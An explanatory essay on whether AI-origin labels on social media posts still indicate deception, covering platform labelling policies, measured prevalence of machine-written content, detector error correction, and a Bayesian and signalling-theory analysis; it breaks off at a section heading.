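# Is Machine-Made Content Still a Sign of Deception?

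## What is an AI label, and what was it meant to tell people?

An AI label is a visible notice that generative AI made or altered a piece of text, a picture, a recording or a video. Generative AI is software that produces new material on request. Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and TikTok all attach these labels to some posts. Platforms began to introduce them in 2023 and 2024, when realistic machine-made media was still new to most people and much of the public discussion was about fakery.

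Suppose a bakery advertises its Easter buns with a drawing of a rabbit that the owner made with an image generator, and the advert is labelled "AI-generated". In the same feed, someone has posted a photograph of a flooded high street, captioned as the reader's own town that morning. The photograph was taken with a real camera, but in another country six years earlier, and it has no label. A reader who takes the AI label as a warning will be suspicious of the bakery's advert but not of the flood photograph.

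These posts show the difference between three properties that people often confuse. Content is synthetic, or machine-made, if a generative AI system generated or substantially altered it. It is false if what it asserts does not match the facts. It is deceptive if someone presents it to make an audience believe something its maker knows is false, including about who made it. The rabbit is synthetic but neither false nor deceptive. The flood post is false, and also deceptive if whoever wrote the caption knew where the picture came from. A neighbour who shares it in good faith is mistaken rather than dishonest.

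Knowing whether footage is AI-made does not always tell viewers whether the event it shows happened. *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation* (Čejková, 2026) describes a Facebook video in which an AI-made report, fronted by a real Czech news anchor, falsely announced that someone had pushed a well-known cardiologist under a metro train. The footage offered as proof was genuine, but it came from an unrelated incident in New York. During the Israel–Iran war of June 2025, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Tehran's Evin Prison. An attack on the prison had taken place, but forensic analysts later judged the video probably AI-made, according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026).

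### How a label gets onto a post

A platform has four ways to find out that AI was used in a post. The simplest is to ask the person uploading it. A declaration is decent evidence that the uploader used AI, since few people have a reason to invent it. The lack of one is very weak evidence that they didn't, because the people with the most to hide are the least likely to declare it. In 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered such a case. A Facebook page posing as a news outlet had posted an AI-made video of ruined buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa, with the words "Live now" over it, and had drawn more than 700,000 views. The Board remarked that a user who was already misrepresenting the page would not have declared the use of AI.

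Metadata, the information a file carries alongside the picture, depends less on the uploader's honesty. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. Its Content Credentials store a cryptographically signed record in the file of the content's provenance, meaning where it came from and how people changed it. An intact credential can show that a particular program generated or edited the file, but a missing one proves nothing, because some generators attach no metadata and anyone can strip it out before uploading.

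An invisible watermark is a pattern that a generator adds to the pixels or sound of its output, which people do not notice but software can detect. Detecting the pattern links the content to a generator that uses it. Content without a detectable pattern may still be machine-made, because its generator may not use that watermark or somebody may have damaged it. Mozilla's *In Transparency We Trust* compared watermarks with visible notices and other methods, and concluded that none of the common approaches was adequate.

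Labels can also come from detection software, which looks for statistical traces that generators leave behind. It returns a probability, can miss content from unfamiliar generators, and sometimes flags real camera footage. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, since May 2026 the platform has automatically labelled videos when its systems detect significant photorealistic use of AI that the creator has not disclosed. A creator who disagrees can change the label, but it is permanent if the file carries C2PA metadata marking it as fully generated. This suggests that YouTube trusts the metadata more than its own detection systems.

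Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would establish only the content's origin. A flawless detector would classify the rabbit as "machine-made" and the flood as "camera". Lacsina reported in *Posting AI images on Facebook or Instagram?* that Instagram introduced a "Captured with a camera" label in December 2026 for photographs and videos whose capture it can verify. The flood picture could qualify despite the lie in its caption, because Instagram checks the file.

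### Two aims under one label

In *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023) argued that anyone designing a labeling scheme must first choose between two goals, or at least admit to pursuing both. One is to tell viewers about process, meaning whether somebody used generative AI to make or edit the content, whatever its subject or likely effect. The other is to make content less likely to mislead people, whether or not it involves AI. Their examples of content that can mislead without AI include a picture with an inaccurate caption and footage spliced out of context. They also give examples of AI-made content that misleads nobody, such as a family photograph from which an algorithm has removed strangers in the background.

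The 2023 brief used "process-based" for labels about how content was made and "impact-based" for labels about its potential to mislead. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels in two survey experiments. It kept the term "process-based" for notices such as "AI-generated", but replaced "impact-based" with "harm-based" for notices such as a warning that an image "could mislead people".

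The 2023 brief also gives reasons for preferring process labels that don't depend on fear of fakes. Openness about origin may be worth having for its own sake. It can also be easier and less contentious for a platform to estimate how a picture was made than to judge whether its message is true. And people who distrust fact-checkers may listen to a neutral note. These are reasonable arguments, but each supports a label that passes no judgement. Wittenberg and colleagues therefore recommended that a process label have neutral wording and probably not affect a post's ranking, whereas a platform might reasonably demote content it has labelled as misleading. Experiments can test whether viewers treat a neutral label as neutral, and early evidence already gave reason to doubt that they do.

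Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses both kinds of label. Its "AI info" label is a process label. Its "High Risk" label is for content that creates a particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public on an important matter, and a "High Risk AI" version covers cases where AI was used to create or alter the content. Only Meta's in-house policy staff can apply the two high-risk labels, after human review. According to the Oversight Board, the content must also show reliable signs that someone created or altered it digitally. The flood photograph shows none, because nobody altered it. So even Meta's labels against deception depend first on how the file was made. The false caption would need a fact-checker's rating, and in January 2025 Meta announced that it was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States in favour of notes written by users.

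### Why origin once stood in for deception

For some years, the choice between the two aims made little practical difference. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces the rules on synthetic media back to deepfakes, which falsely appear to show real people, places or events. New image-generating networks made deepfakes possible in the 2010s, and people soon used them for disinformation, scams and sexual images of people who had not consented. American states began to pass laws against harmful deepfakes in 2019. Meta's 2020 rule covered only videos that AI had created or altered to make a person seem to say something they had not said. When Meta revised the rule in 2024, it explained that in 2020 "realistic AI-generated content was rare" (quoted in MediaPost's *Meta To Expand AI Content Labels*).

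Treating AI use as a sign of deception was reasonable while AI use was rare. If few honest publishers use a tool and a good share of its users are hoaxers, traces of the tool are grounds for suspicion, even though using it isn't dishonest in itself. AI use was also easier to check for than deception, because software can search millions of files for a metadata field, but no field records whether the uploader is lying.

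Machine origin was an imperfect sign of deception from the start. It missed deceptive uses of ordinary footage, which researchers call "cheapfakes" and which, according to the 2023 MIT brief, could do as much damage as wholly synthetic media. Some early deepfakes also weren't meant to fool anyone. The realistic videos of the actor Tom Cruise came from an account named "deeptomcruise", and First Draft's *From deepfakes to TikTok filters* pointed out how easily viewers had missed that disclosure. So machine origin was at best a fair reason to look more closely at a realistic video, and a photograph could not be trusted just because it came from a camera.

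### "Made with AI"

The trouble became public in the spring of 2024. The Oversight Board had advised Meta to stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule, and to label it instead. The Board's *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy* records that the Board also wanted the policy to apply to content regardless of how anyone had created or altered it. Meta adopted labelling, but its broadest label, "Made with AI", described only the content's origin. The label began to appear in May, on posts whose uploaders had declared AI use and on images whose files contained the industry's standard AI markers.

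Photographers soon found the label on their photographs. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reported that, in tests of Adobe's editing programs by the trade site PetaPixel, using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" of a picture was enough to trigger the label. Pictures edited with a similar Adobe tool, Generative Remove, which deletes an object and fills the hole with AI-made pixels, got no label. PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as 'Made With AI'* (2024) explained that generative fill wrote C2PA data into the file and Generative Remove did not.

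Fully generated images, meanwhile, could go unlabeled. According to its help page in June 2024, Instagram required users to declare realistic AI video and audio but not AI images. It labeled images only if its systems detected a signal, and it warned that some AI content would have no label. A real wedding portrait could therefore be labeled because the photographer had removed a speck of dust, while a generated image of a wedding that never happened could go unlabeled because the generator wrote no metadata.

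On 1 July Meta changed the words to "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. Meta conceded that the labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations" and blamed retouching tools that left the standard markers in pictures, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash* (2024). Meta's case study for the Partnership on AI, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, also described creators as surprised that minor edits had triggered the label. The new wording did not change which pictures received the label, as PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) noted when Meta revised the scheme again that September.

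Meta treated the photographers' anger as a problem of calibration, and in part it was. "Made with AI" is a poor description of a photograph with one speck removed. *Understanding AI transparency* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026) reports research showing that a generic AI label tends to make people assume AI produced the whole thing. But calibration doesn't fully explain the anger. The photographers had used generative AI, and a purely informative notice saying so should have bothered them no more than a note of the lens. They objected because they expected viewers to read the label as an accusation. Nobody measured what viewers actually concluded, so the episode is weak evidence about audiences. It is better evidence about makers. By mid-2024, the traces Meta was searching for turned up in the routine work of people with nothing to hide, because generative tools had become a menu item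 in software they already used.

Later that year, the Washington technology think tank ITIF went further in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024), arguing that most of what generative systems produce is beneficial and harmless, and that policymakers should stop singling it out. ITIF gave no count to support the first claim, but whether AI origin can serve as a sign of deception depends on whether that claim is true.

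Platforms have since defined more carefully what needs a label. Under the rules that Meta announced on 2 December 2026, realistic AI-made images need a label, as video and audio already did, while cartoons and minor edits are exempt. The bakery's rabbit is exempt because it is a drawing, but a photorealistic bun would need a label. Posts that break the rule are no longer recommended, though the label itself does not reduce a post's reach. Realism is a sensible thing to test for, because only content that looks real can pass for a record of something that happened, but it falls well short of a test for deceit.

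The two aims, telling people how content was made and fighting deception, are still mixed together. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Instagram's stated reason for the change, which is that people who see something that looks real want to know whether AI made it. But the article introduces the change as part of a fight against misleading content. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that realistic AI posts are still allowed "as long as it's labeled as fake". The label actually means that AI made the content, whereas "fake" implies that the content is dishonest.

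Whether the slip matters depends on how often it would mislead a reader. If someone knows only that a machine made a post, how much more should they suspect that somebody is trying to deceive them, now that the baker and the hoaxer use the same tools?

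## How common is machine-made content now?

AI labels are little help in measuring how common machine-made content is, because most people who use AI don't declare it. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) checked 200 newspaper articles that a detector had flagged and found that only seven disclosed any use of AI. Researchers therefore run detection software over large samples and report the share it flags. For text, their figures range from under 1% to about half. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted, and some from the detectors' mistakes.

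### Web pages

Three large counts of web text came out in 2026, all using pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web roughly once a month. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covers every language. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, covers only English pages. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles.

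| Study | Unit counted | Sample | Detector | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language with at least 500 characters of text | 5.1 million pages, 2019 to August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English; corrected for errors | 24% in August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | 490,000 pages, 2021 to July 2026 | Open Pangram, uncorrected | 10% in July 2026; 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release |
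| Graphite | English articles and listicles of at least 100 words, by date of publication | 55,400 articles, 2020 to March 2026 | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, uncorrected | 50% of those published in early 2026 |

The age of the pages explains much of the difference. A snapshot of the web includes pages written long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and these lower the overall share of machine-made content. When Bestvater and colleagues kept only pages published after that, the share rose from 10% to 35%. Dolezal and colleagues also found 35% for new websites, using a different archive. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date that software can read, and the Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset of the web.

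Graphite also counted only pages whose code identifies them as articles, leaving out shop pages, forums and home pages. Companies commission many of these articles to attract search traffic, and a chatbot is far cheaper than a writer who charges hundreds of dollars. Half is a believable figure for these articles, but it doesn't describe the whole internet or what people read. Graphite reports that AI-written articles mostly don't appear in Google and ChatGPT results.

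Graphite's estimate of the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. The share that Visokay and colleagues measured has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from less than 5 a year in the two years before. Both can be right, because if half of all new articles are machine-written, each month's new pages still raise the share in the whole archive. Other kinds of page may also be catching up with articles.

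### How detector errors distort a count

It is still unclear why two studies that used the same archive and the same open detector got such different answers for English. To see how much detector error could explain, suppose that 100 pages in a sample of 10,000, or 1%, are machine-written. A detector catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 human-written pages, or 198. It flags 288 pages in total, or 2.9% of the sample, which is nearly three times the true share, and more than two-thirds of the flagged pages are human-written. If 5,000 of the pages were machine-written instead, the same detector would flag 4,500 of them and 100 human-written pages. Its estimate would be 46%, slightly below the true share, and only about one flag in fifty would be wrong.

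Anyone who knows the error rates can undo the distortion with a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate − miss rate)

In the first case this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (1 − 0.02 − 0.10) = 0.01, the 1% we started with. The error rates are hard to find. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applied the correction to scientific papers and got the false-positive rate by running its detectors on papers from before ChatGPT, where nearly every flag must be a mistake.

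Visokay and colleagues did the same with web pages from before 2022. They had set their detector to wrongly flag 1% of human test texts, but it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. Without a correction, errors that frequent would make any low estimate unreliable. They also corrected for machine text that the detector missed, so their estimate can exceed the raw share of flags. They put the true share between 22.9% and 24.4%, but that range is probably too narrow. Their own analysis found that the second detector, Binoculars, was hardly better than chance at telling machine text from human text on web pages, so the result depends heavily on Open Pangram.

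Correcting for detector errors doesn't close the gap between Pew's estimate and that of Visokay and colleagues. If Pew's detector missed 28% of machine text, as the same model did in one of Visokay and colleagues' tests, and wrongly flagged 1% of human pages, Pew's 10% would become about 13%. Visokay and colleagues put the share for English-only pages at 33%. They excluded very short pages, and their detector setting seems to have flagged text more readily, since Pew's flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Neither study shows how much each choice contributes to the gap. Together, they support only a range, from about a tenth to a third of English pages.

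Machine-made content is hard to count partly because the boundary between writing and editing is unclear. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors very rarely labelled an essay "AI". Pangram made far more mistakes when "mixed" labels also counted as AI, and GPTZero's error rate grew about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts both counted. Figures for fully machine-written text are therefore more reliable than figures that include text a person wrote and a chatbot polished.

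The two studies do agree that machine-written text is most common on .com sites and least common on .gov and .edu sites. Visokay and colleagues put it at nearly 30% for .com and about 6% for .gov and .edu. They also ranked sites in groups by how many other sites link to them and how important those sites are. Machine-written text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages on the least connected. The least-connected group includes small businesses and personal sites, among them a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant, and the bakery's website would probably belong there. The two least-connected groups account for nearly four-fifths of the growth since 2021.

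### Social media posts

Common Crawl misses most of social media, and detectors do badly on short text. The best figures for social media come from Pangram, a detector company that asked users of its browser extension to share what it flagged as they scrolled. According to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*, the data cover 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words on LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit. Users saw these posts, whereas the web studies can't show that anyone saw the pages they covered.

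Pangram classed 13.8% of the posts, and a quarter of those over 250 words, as fully AI-generated, according to figures quoted in *As social networks fill up with AI slop*. The rate varied widely by platform. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives 41% for long posts on LinkedIn, 29% on X, 13% on Reddit and 10% on Substack. For posts of 50 to 250 words, the share was 30% on LinkedIn, 9% on X and 3% on Reddit. LinkedIn supplied about a third of the posts and 62% of those flagged, so without it the overall rate would fall to roughly 8%.

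People who install an AI detector are not typical readers. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, argued that these users see less AI text than others because they mute the accounts that post it. He may be right, but people whose feeds are full of AI text also have the most reason to install a detector.

The share of machine-written text depends heavily on the setting, and on Reddit it appears to be small. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) examined 9 million long comments from 2022 to 2024 with a different detector and found that machine-written text was marginal, with monthly peaks of up to about 8% in a few communities. It counted only near-certain cases, so these are low estimates. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared comments in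 communities where people ask for information with comments elsewhere on the site and found no extra rise in machine-written answers. In its own data, Pangram classified 98% of Reddit replies as human. People seem to use AI for posts they sign and expect to be judged on, and to write their own replies in arguments.

### Newspapers and election campaigns

Russell and colleagues ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It classified 9.1% as at least partly machine-written, and somewhat more than half of those as wholly machine-written. Some of the researchers work for Pangram, but an outside test found its false-positive rate on news text to be below 0.1%, which is too low for false positives to account for the 9.1%.

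Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 used AI in 1.7% of their articles, compared with 9.3% for smaller papers. Weather stories had the highest rate of any topic, 28%, because forecasts are data that software can turn into sentences. One chain, Advance Publications, used AI in 81% of its weather reports. The rate for stories about war and conflict was 4.3%. For articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish, it was 31%, which suggests that local papers use AI to translate. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, the rate was 0.7% for news articles and 4.5% for opinion pieces, many of them by prominent guest writers.

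Politicians use AI at about the same rate. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) covers the websites, X posts and emails of 12,977 candidates for American office between 2023 and 2025. The AI detector Pangram flagged 7.6% of nearly 30,000 text samples, including 8.2% of those from X and 3.7% of those from emails. The 129 candidates who reported spending money on AI mostly bought tools for contacting voters and organising work, and only four paid for one that can make images or graphics.

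The same study estimated that 6.1% of about 104,000 pictures were AI-made, but that number is much less reliable. The researchers tested their image detector, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on 340 pictures, half of them AI-made. It classified 78% correctly and wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 ordinary pictures, or roughly one in ten. At that rate, it would flag more than 6.1% of a collection with no AI images. The detector must wrongly flag campaign photographs less often than the test pictures, but nobody knows how much less often. So the 6.1% could be mostly real AI images or mostly errors. This also weakens the study's finding that none of 505 flagged X posts disclosed AI, since some of those pictures may not have been AI-made.

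### Images and video

Better figures for images and video come from small samples that people checked by hand. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) coded 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026, and judged 177 of them, or 35%, to be wholly or partly generated or manipulated. Ordinary users would see a lower rate, because the researchers searched for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and took a fifth of the posts from searches for terms like "deepfake" and "madewithai". The 35% also includes digital graphics that any drawing program could have produced. But the coders counted only clear cases, and they found no clear signs in five posts that the platform itself had labelled as AI.

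Of the 177 posts, 75 met the European Union's definition of a deepfake. Among the 400 posts from searches without an AI term, 43 (11%) did. Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit by the research group AI Forensics, which found AI content in about a quarter of the top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. The audit's figure is probably the closest to what an ordinary search would return.

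The platforms' own labels are a poor measure of how common AI content is. In the larger collection of 10,722 posts, 34% of Instagram posts and 5% of X posts carried an AI label. Instagram may have more AI content, or it may label a larger share of it.

For video, the only large number is an estimate of how many clips people generate. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) adds up figures disclosed by companies and puts the total at 6.2 to 9.5 billion a year, well over a third of them from a single service, Grok Imagine. Most of those clips may never be published, and the study gives no total of published videos for comparison. It lists uses ranging from entertainment, personalised advertising and teaching to propaganda. Professional use is no longer unusual either, since Netflix reported in July 2026 that about 300 of its titles involved generative AI somewhere in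 production.

### How far "ubiquitous" is true

Machine-written text is close to common in long, promotional or professional English prose. Someone who reads LinkedIn or looks up household advice will see it every day, mostly on mundane subjects. In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts and compared the fifth of authors who relied on AI most with the fifth who relied on it least. The heavy users wrote more about jobs and less about politics, which made up 1.6% of their posts and 5.9% of the light users' posts.

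Readers can still expect a human author nearly every time in the big national papers' reporting, on government websites and in conversations between strangers on Reddit. Apart from the Reddit figures, nearly all the figures for text rely wholly or partly on Pangram's detection models, so a blind spot in those models would cause the same error across studies and make their results seem to agree.

Synthetic pictures and video can safely be called common, but calling them ubiquitous would be a guess. None of these studies measured how common synthetic audio is, which is a problem because platforms put their AI labels on images, video and audio, and hardly ever on text.

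## Why would widespread honest use make AI origin a weaker sign?

AI origin helps to pick out deceptive posts only if it is more common among them than among honest ones. Once honest users such as bakers also use image generators, a post's AI origin may give a reader less reason to suspect it, even if far more hoaxes are AI-made than before.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' theorem, named after the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, shows how far a piece of evidence should change an estimate. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of something are the chance that it is so divided by the chance that it isn't. If 2% of posts are deceptive, the odds that a random post is deceptive are 2 to 98, or about 0.02. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

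odds of deception after seeing the sign = odds of deception before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how often the sign appears in the two groups. For AI origin:

likelihood ratio = P(AI | deceptive) ÷ P(AI | honest)

Here P(AI | deceptive) is the share of deceptive posts that are AI-made, and P(AI | honest) is the share of honest posts that are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) describes the ratio of the first to the second as a measure of how much better a hypothesis predicts the evidence than its negation does. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that an AI-made post is deceptive, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, which makes AI origin useless as a sign.

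The odds of deception before seeing the sign come from the base rate, which is how common deception is among posts of that kind. Forgetting it leads to bad mistakes even when the sign is a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* gives the example of Joe, a random member of a population in which 3% use heroin. He tests positive on a test that detects 95% of users and wrongly flags 10% of non-users. The likelihood ratio is 9.5, which is strong evidence, but the chance that Joe uses heroin is still only 22.7% because false alarms outnumber true detections. The same was true of the AI detector when only 1% of pages were machine-made.

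### One feed at two times

Suppose a feed holds 10,000 posts, of which 200 (2%) are deceptive. The other 9,800 are honest, even if some are mistaken. All these numbers are invented. In an early period, when AI tools are rare, deceivers use AI in 10% of their posts and honest people in 1% of theirs. Later the shares rise to 50% and 40%.

| | Early period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made posts among the 200 deceptive ones | 20 (10%) | 100 (50%) |
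| AI-made posts among the 9,800 honest ones | 98 (1%) | 3,920 (40%) |
| Likelihood ratio of AI origin | 10 | 1.25 |
| Chance that an AI-made post is deceptive | 17% | 2.5% |
| Chance that a post made without AI is deceptive | 1.8% | 1.7% |

The early result comes from 20 deceptive posts among 118 AI-made ones, and the later result from 100 among 4,020. Deceptive AI-made posts in this feed increased fivefold, while honest ones increased fortyfold. Someone who suspected every AI-made post would have suspected about five honest posts for each deceptive one in the early period, and 39 in the later period.

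The ratio falls whenever honest use grows by a larger multiple than deceptive use. If both had grown tenfold, to 100% of deceptive posts and 10% of honest ones, the ratio would still be 10. So the argument depends on many honest people having started to use AI, and it is much stronger for LinkedIn posts than for the news pages of the *New York Times*.

Signs can lose their value without anybody cheating. Donath's *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community* describes how people on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, judged strangers by their email addresses. An address at a well-known oceanographic institute gave weight to a post about the sea. As institutions gave accounts to more of their staff, the same address might belong to a temporary receptionist, so it became weaker evidence of expertise.

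### The ceiling

The share of deceptive posts that are AI-made cannot exceed 100%, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ P(AI | honest). That limit is 100 when 1% of honest posts are AI-made, 10 when 10% are, and 2.5 when 40% are. If every deceiver in the later period used AI, 200 of the 4,120 AI-made posts would be deceptive, or 4.9%.

This limit is useful because we can estimate it without knowing what deceivers do, which is hard to measure. Honest use is easier to estimate because, where deception is rare, the AI share of all content is close to the AI share of honest content. Graphite found that about half of the new English articles it counted were AI-generated. If few of those articles are deceptive, the limit for that kind of page is near 2. Russell and colleagues found AI in 1.7% of articles at the larger American newspapers, so the limit there is near 60. That high limit shows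 only that AI origin could be a good sign of deception in those newspapers.

The limit also depends on how broadly one defines the sign. Any use of AI would include correcting spelling and removing dust from a wedding portrait, so it will be common among honest posts and can only be a weak sign of deception. A realistic AI-generated scene of a real politician taking a bribe is much rarer among honest posts, so it can be a much stronger sign.

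### A label is a different sign from AI origin

Readers usually can't tell where a picture came from by looking at it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study in which people told AI-made faces from photographs no better than chance, and training helped very little. Readers therefore depend on labels, and *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) notes that current labelling schemes often rely on uploaders to add them.

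A voluntary label is evidence of two facts, that the post is AI-made and that its maker was willing to admit it. Its likelihood ratio is the ratio for AI origin multiplied by a second ratio, which compares how often the two groups declare their AI use:

likelihood ratio of a label = likelihood ratio of AI origin × (deceivers' labelling rate ÷ honest users' labelling rate)

Suppose that honest users label 60% of their AI-made posts and deceivers label 10%. In the later period, the likelihood ratio for a labelled post is then 1.25 × (10 ÷ 60), or about 0.21. There are 2,352 labelled honest posts and 10 labelled deceptive ones, so a labelled post has about a 0.4% chance of being deceptive. That is about a fifth of the base rate, so the label should make a reader less suspicious.

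If labelling habits had been the same in the early period, the ratio would have been 10 × (10 ÷ 60), or about 1.7, and a labelled post would have had a 3.3% chance of being deceptive. The label would have been a weak warning. The spread of honest use is enough by itself to make it mildly reassuring.

A missing label is hardly evidence of anything. In the later period, 190 of the 7,638 unlabelled posts are deceptive, or 2.5%. Real platforms also fail to label much AI-made content. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which platforms labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard AI markers. In the same audit, only a third of the deepfakes that experts identified had a platform label.

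Undeclared AI origin is stronger evidence of deception than AI origin alone. In the example, 90 deceptive posts and 1,568 honest ones are AI-made but not declared as such, so a post of this kind has a 5.4% chance of being deceptive. The likelihood ratio is 2.8, above the ceiling of 2.5 for AI origin alone, because the failure to declare is further evidence. Even so, about 17 of these posts are honest for every deceptive one.

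The labelling rates of 60% and 10% are guesses, and honest users may declare much less, as the newspapers that Russell and colleagues checked did. But the reassurance from a label depends on the ratio of the two rates. Rates of 6% and 1% would also give a 0.4% chance that a labelled post is deceptive, though a tenth as many posts would carry a label. The reassurance would disappear if deceivers declared their AI use 80% as often as honest people did, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

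Labels that software attaches have no such effect. If a detector catches honest and deceptive AI posts at the same rate, its labels have the same ratio as AI origin, 1.25. Most platforms use both methods, so the value of a label depends on the mixture. According to LeeYouk, Meta explains whether a label came from a technical signal or from the uploader, which would let a careful reader treat the two kinds differently.

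### Why honest people are likelier to label

Economists have a theory of when a freely chosen signal is informative. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked what employers can learn from an applicant's education if they can't observe ability. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else.

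Getting the education therefore raises a worker's pay by 1. If the required amount is 1.5, the more productive workers gain because it costs them 0.75, while the less productive would lose because it would cost them 1.5. Only the more productive get educated, so the employer's belief is confirmed, although education adds nothing to anyone's productivity in the example. Any requirement between 1 and 2 has this effect. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

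Using AI fails Spence's condition. Image generators are about as cheap for the baker as for the hoaxer, so both use them, and the use doesn't distinguish them. Declaring AI use comes closer to meeting the condition, because ticking the box takes everyone one click but the consequences differ. The advert for Easter buns works just as well with a label, while a label on the AI-made ruins in Haifa would have shown viewers that they weren't watching live footage, as the people running the page claimed.

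Labeling works against deception only when the lie depends on the content looking real. Someone who sells a useless cure with a generated picture of a smiling doctor can label the picture as AI-generated and lose almost nothing, because the false claim about the cure remains.

Donath borrowed a related distinction from biology. A sender can produce an assessment signal only by having the quality it advertises, as a stag needs strength to carry big horns. A conventional signal gets its meaning from custom, like a "Powerlifter" T-shirt, which anybody can wear. If enough weak people wear the shirt, it stops being a sign of strength. LeeYouk classes self-declared AI labels as conventional signals. If readers came to trust labelled posts, deceivers whose lies could still work with a label would have a reason to add one.

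Donath argued that punishment can keep a conventional signal honest, but someone has to check the signal, and the checker can lose out if the sender proves honest. For example, someone who picks a fight to test whether a person is really a powerlifter will lose if they are. With AI labels, the offence is leaving one off, so platforms have to search unlabelled posts for undeclared AI. That search can also burden honest posters, as it did the photographers who objected to "Made with AI" labels in 2024.

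Honest users also have reasons not to disclose AI use. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing it reduced trust in the person, whether or not disclosure was compulsory. One creator LeeYouk interviewed had not declared edits made with generative fill, partly because they worried that viewers would assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that a plain label penalises using a tool rather than being inaccurate.

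Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, modelled how such a penalty affects creators' choices. They assume that AI makes content cheaper to produce, but that viewers value labelled AI content at only a fraction of its quality. The fraction varies between creators because some audiences mind AI more than others. A creator who hides AI use keeps the full value unless the platform's detector catches it. Viewers then apply the usual discount and a further one for the broken trust, and the platform may add a penalty of its own.

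In a theoretical model, creators whose audiences strongly dislike AI avoid it, those with tolerant audiences use it and say so, and those in between use it and hide it. As AI improves, fewer creators benefit from avoiding it, and the penalty that maximises the platform's profit eventually falls to zero. Suppose a detector is right 60% of the time, there is a further discount of a fifth, and there is no penalty. Creators then do better by hiding their AI use if their viewers value labelled content at less than about 77% of its quality, which is true of about three-quarters of creators in the model. The 77% depends on these assumed values, and the model uses no data on real creators.

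In this model, the creators who hide their use of AI have nothing else to hide. If honest users in the invented feed behaved like them and labelled only 23% of their AI-made posts, a labelled post would have a 1.1% chance of being deceptive instead of 0.4%, and an unlabelled AI-made post would have a 2.9% chance instead of 5.4%. Stigma would therefore make both the label and its absence less informative about deception.

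### If deceivers adopt AI faster

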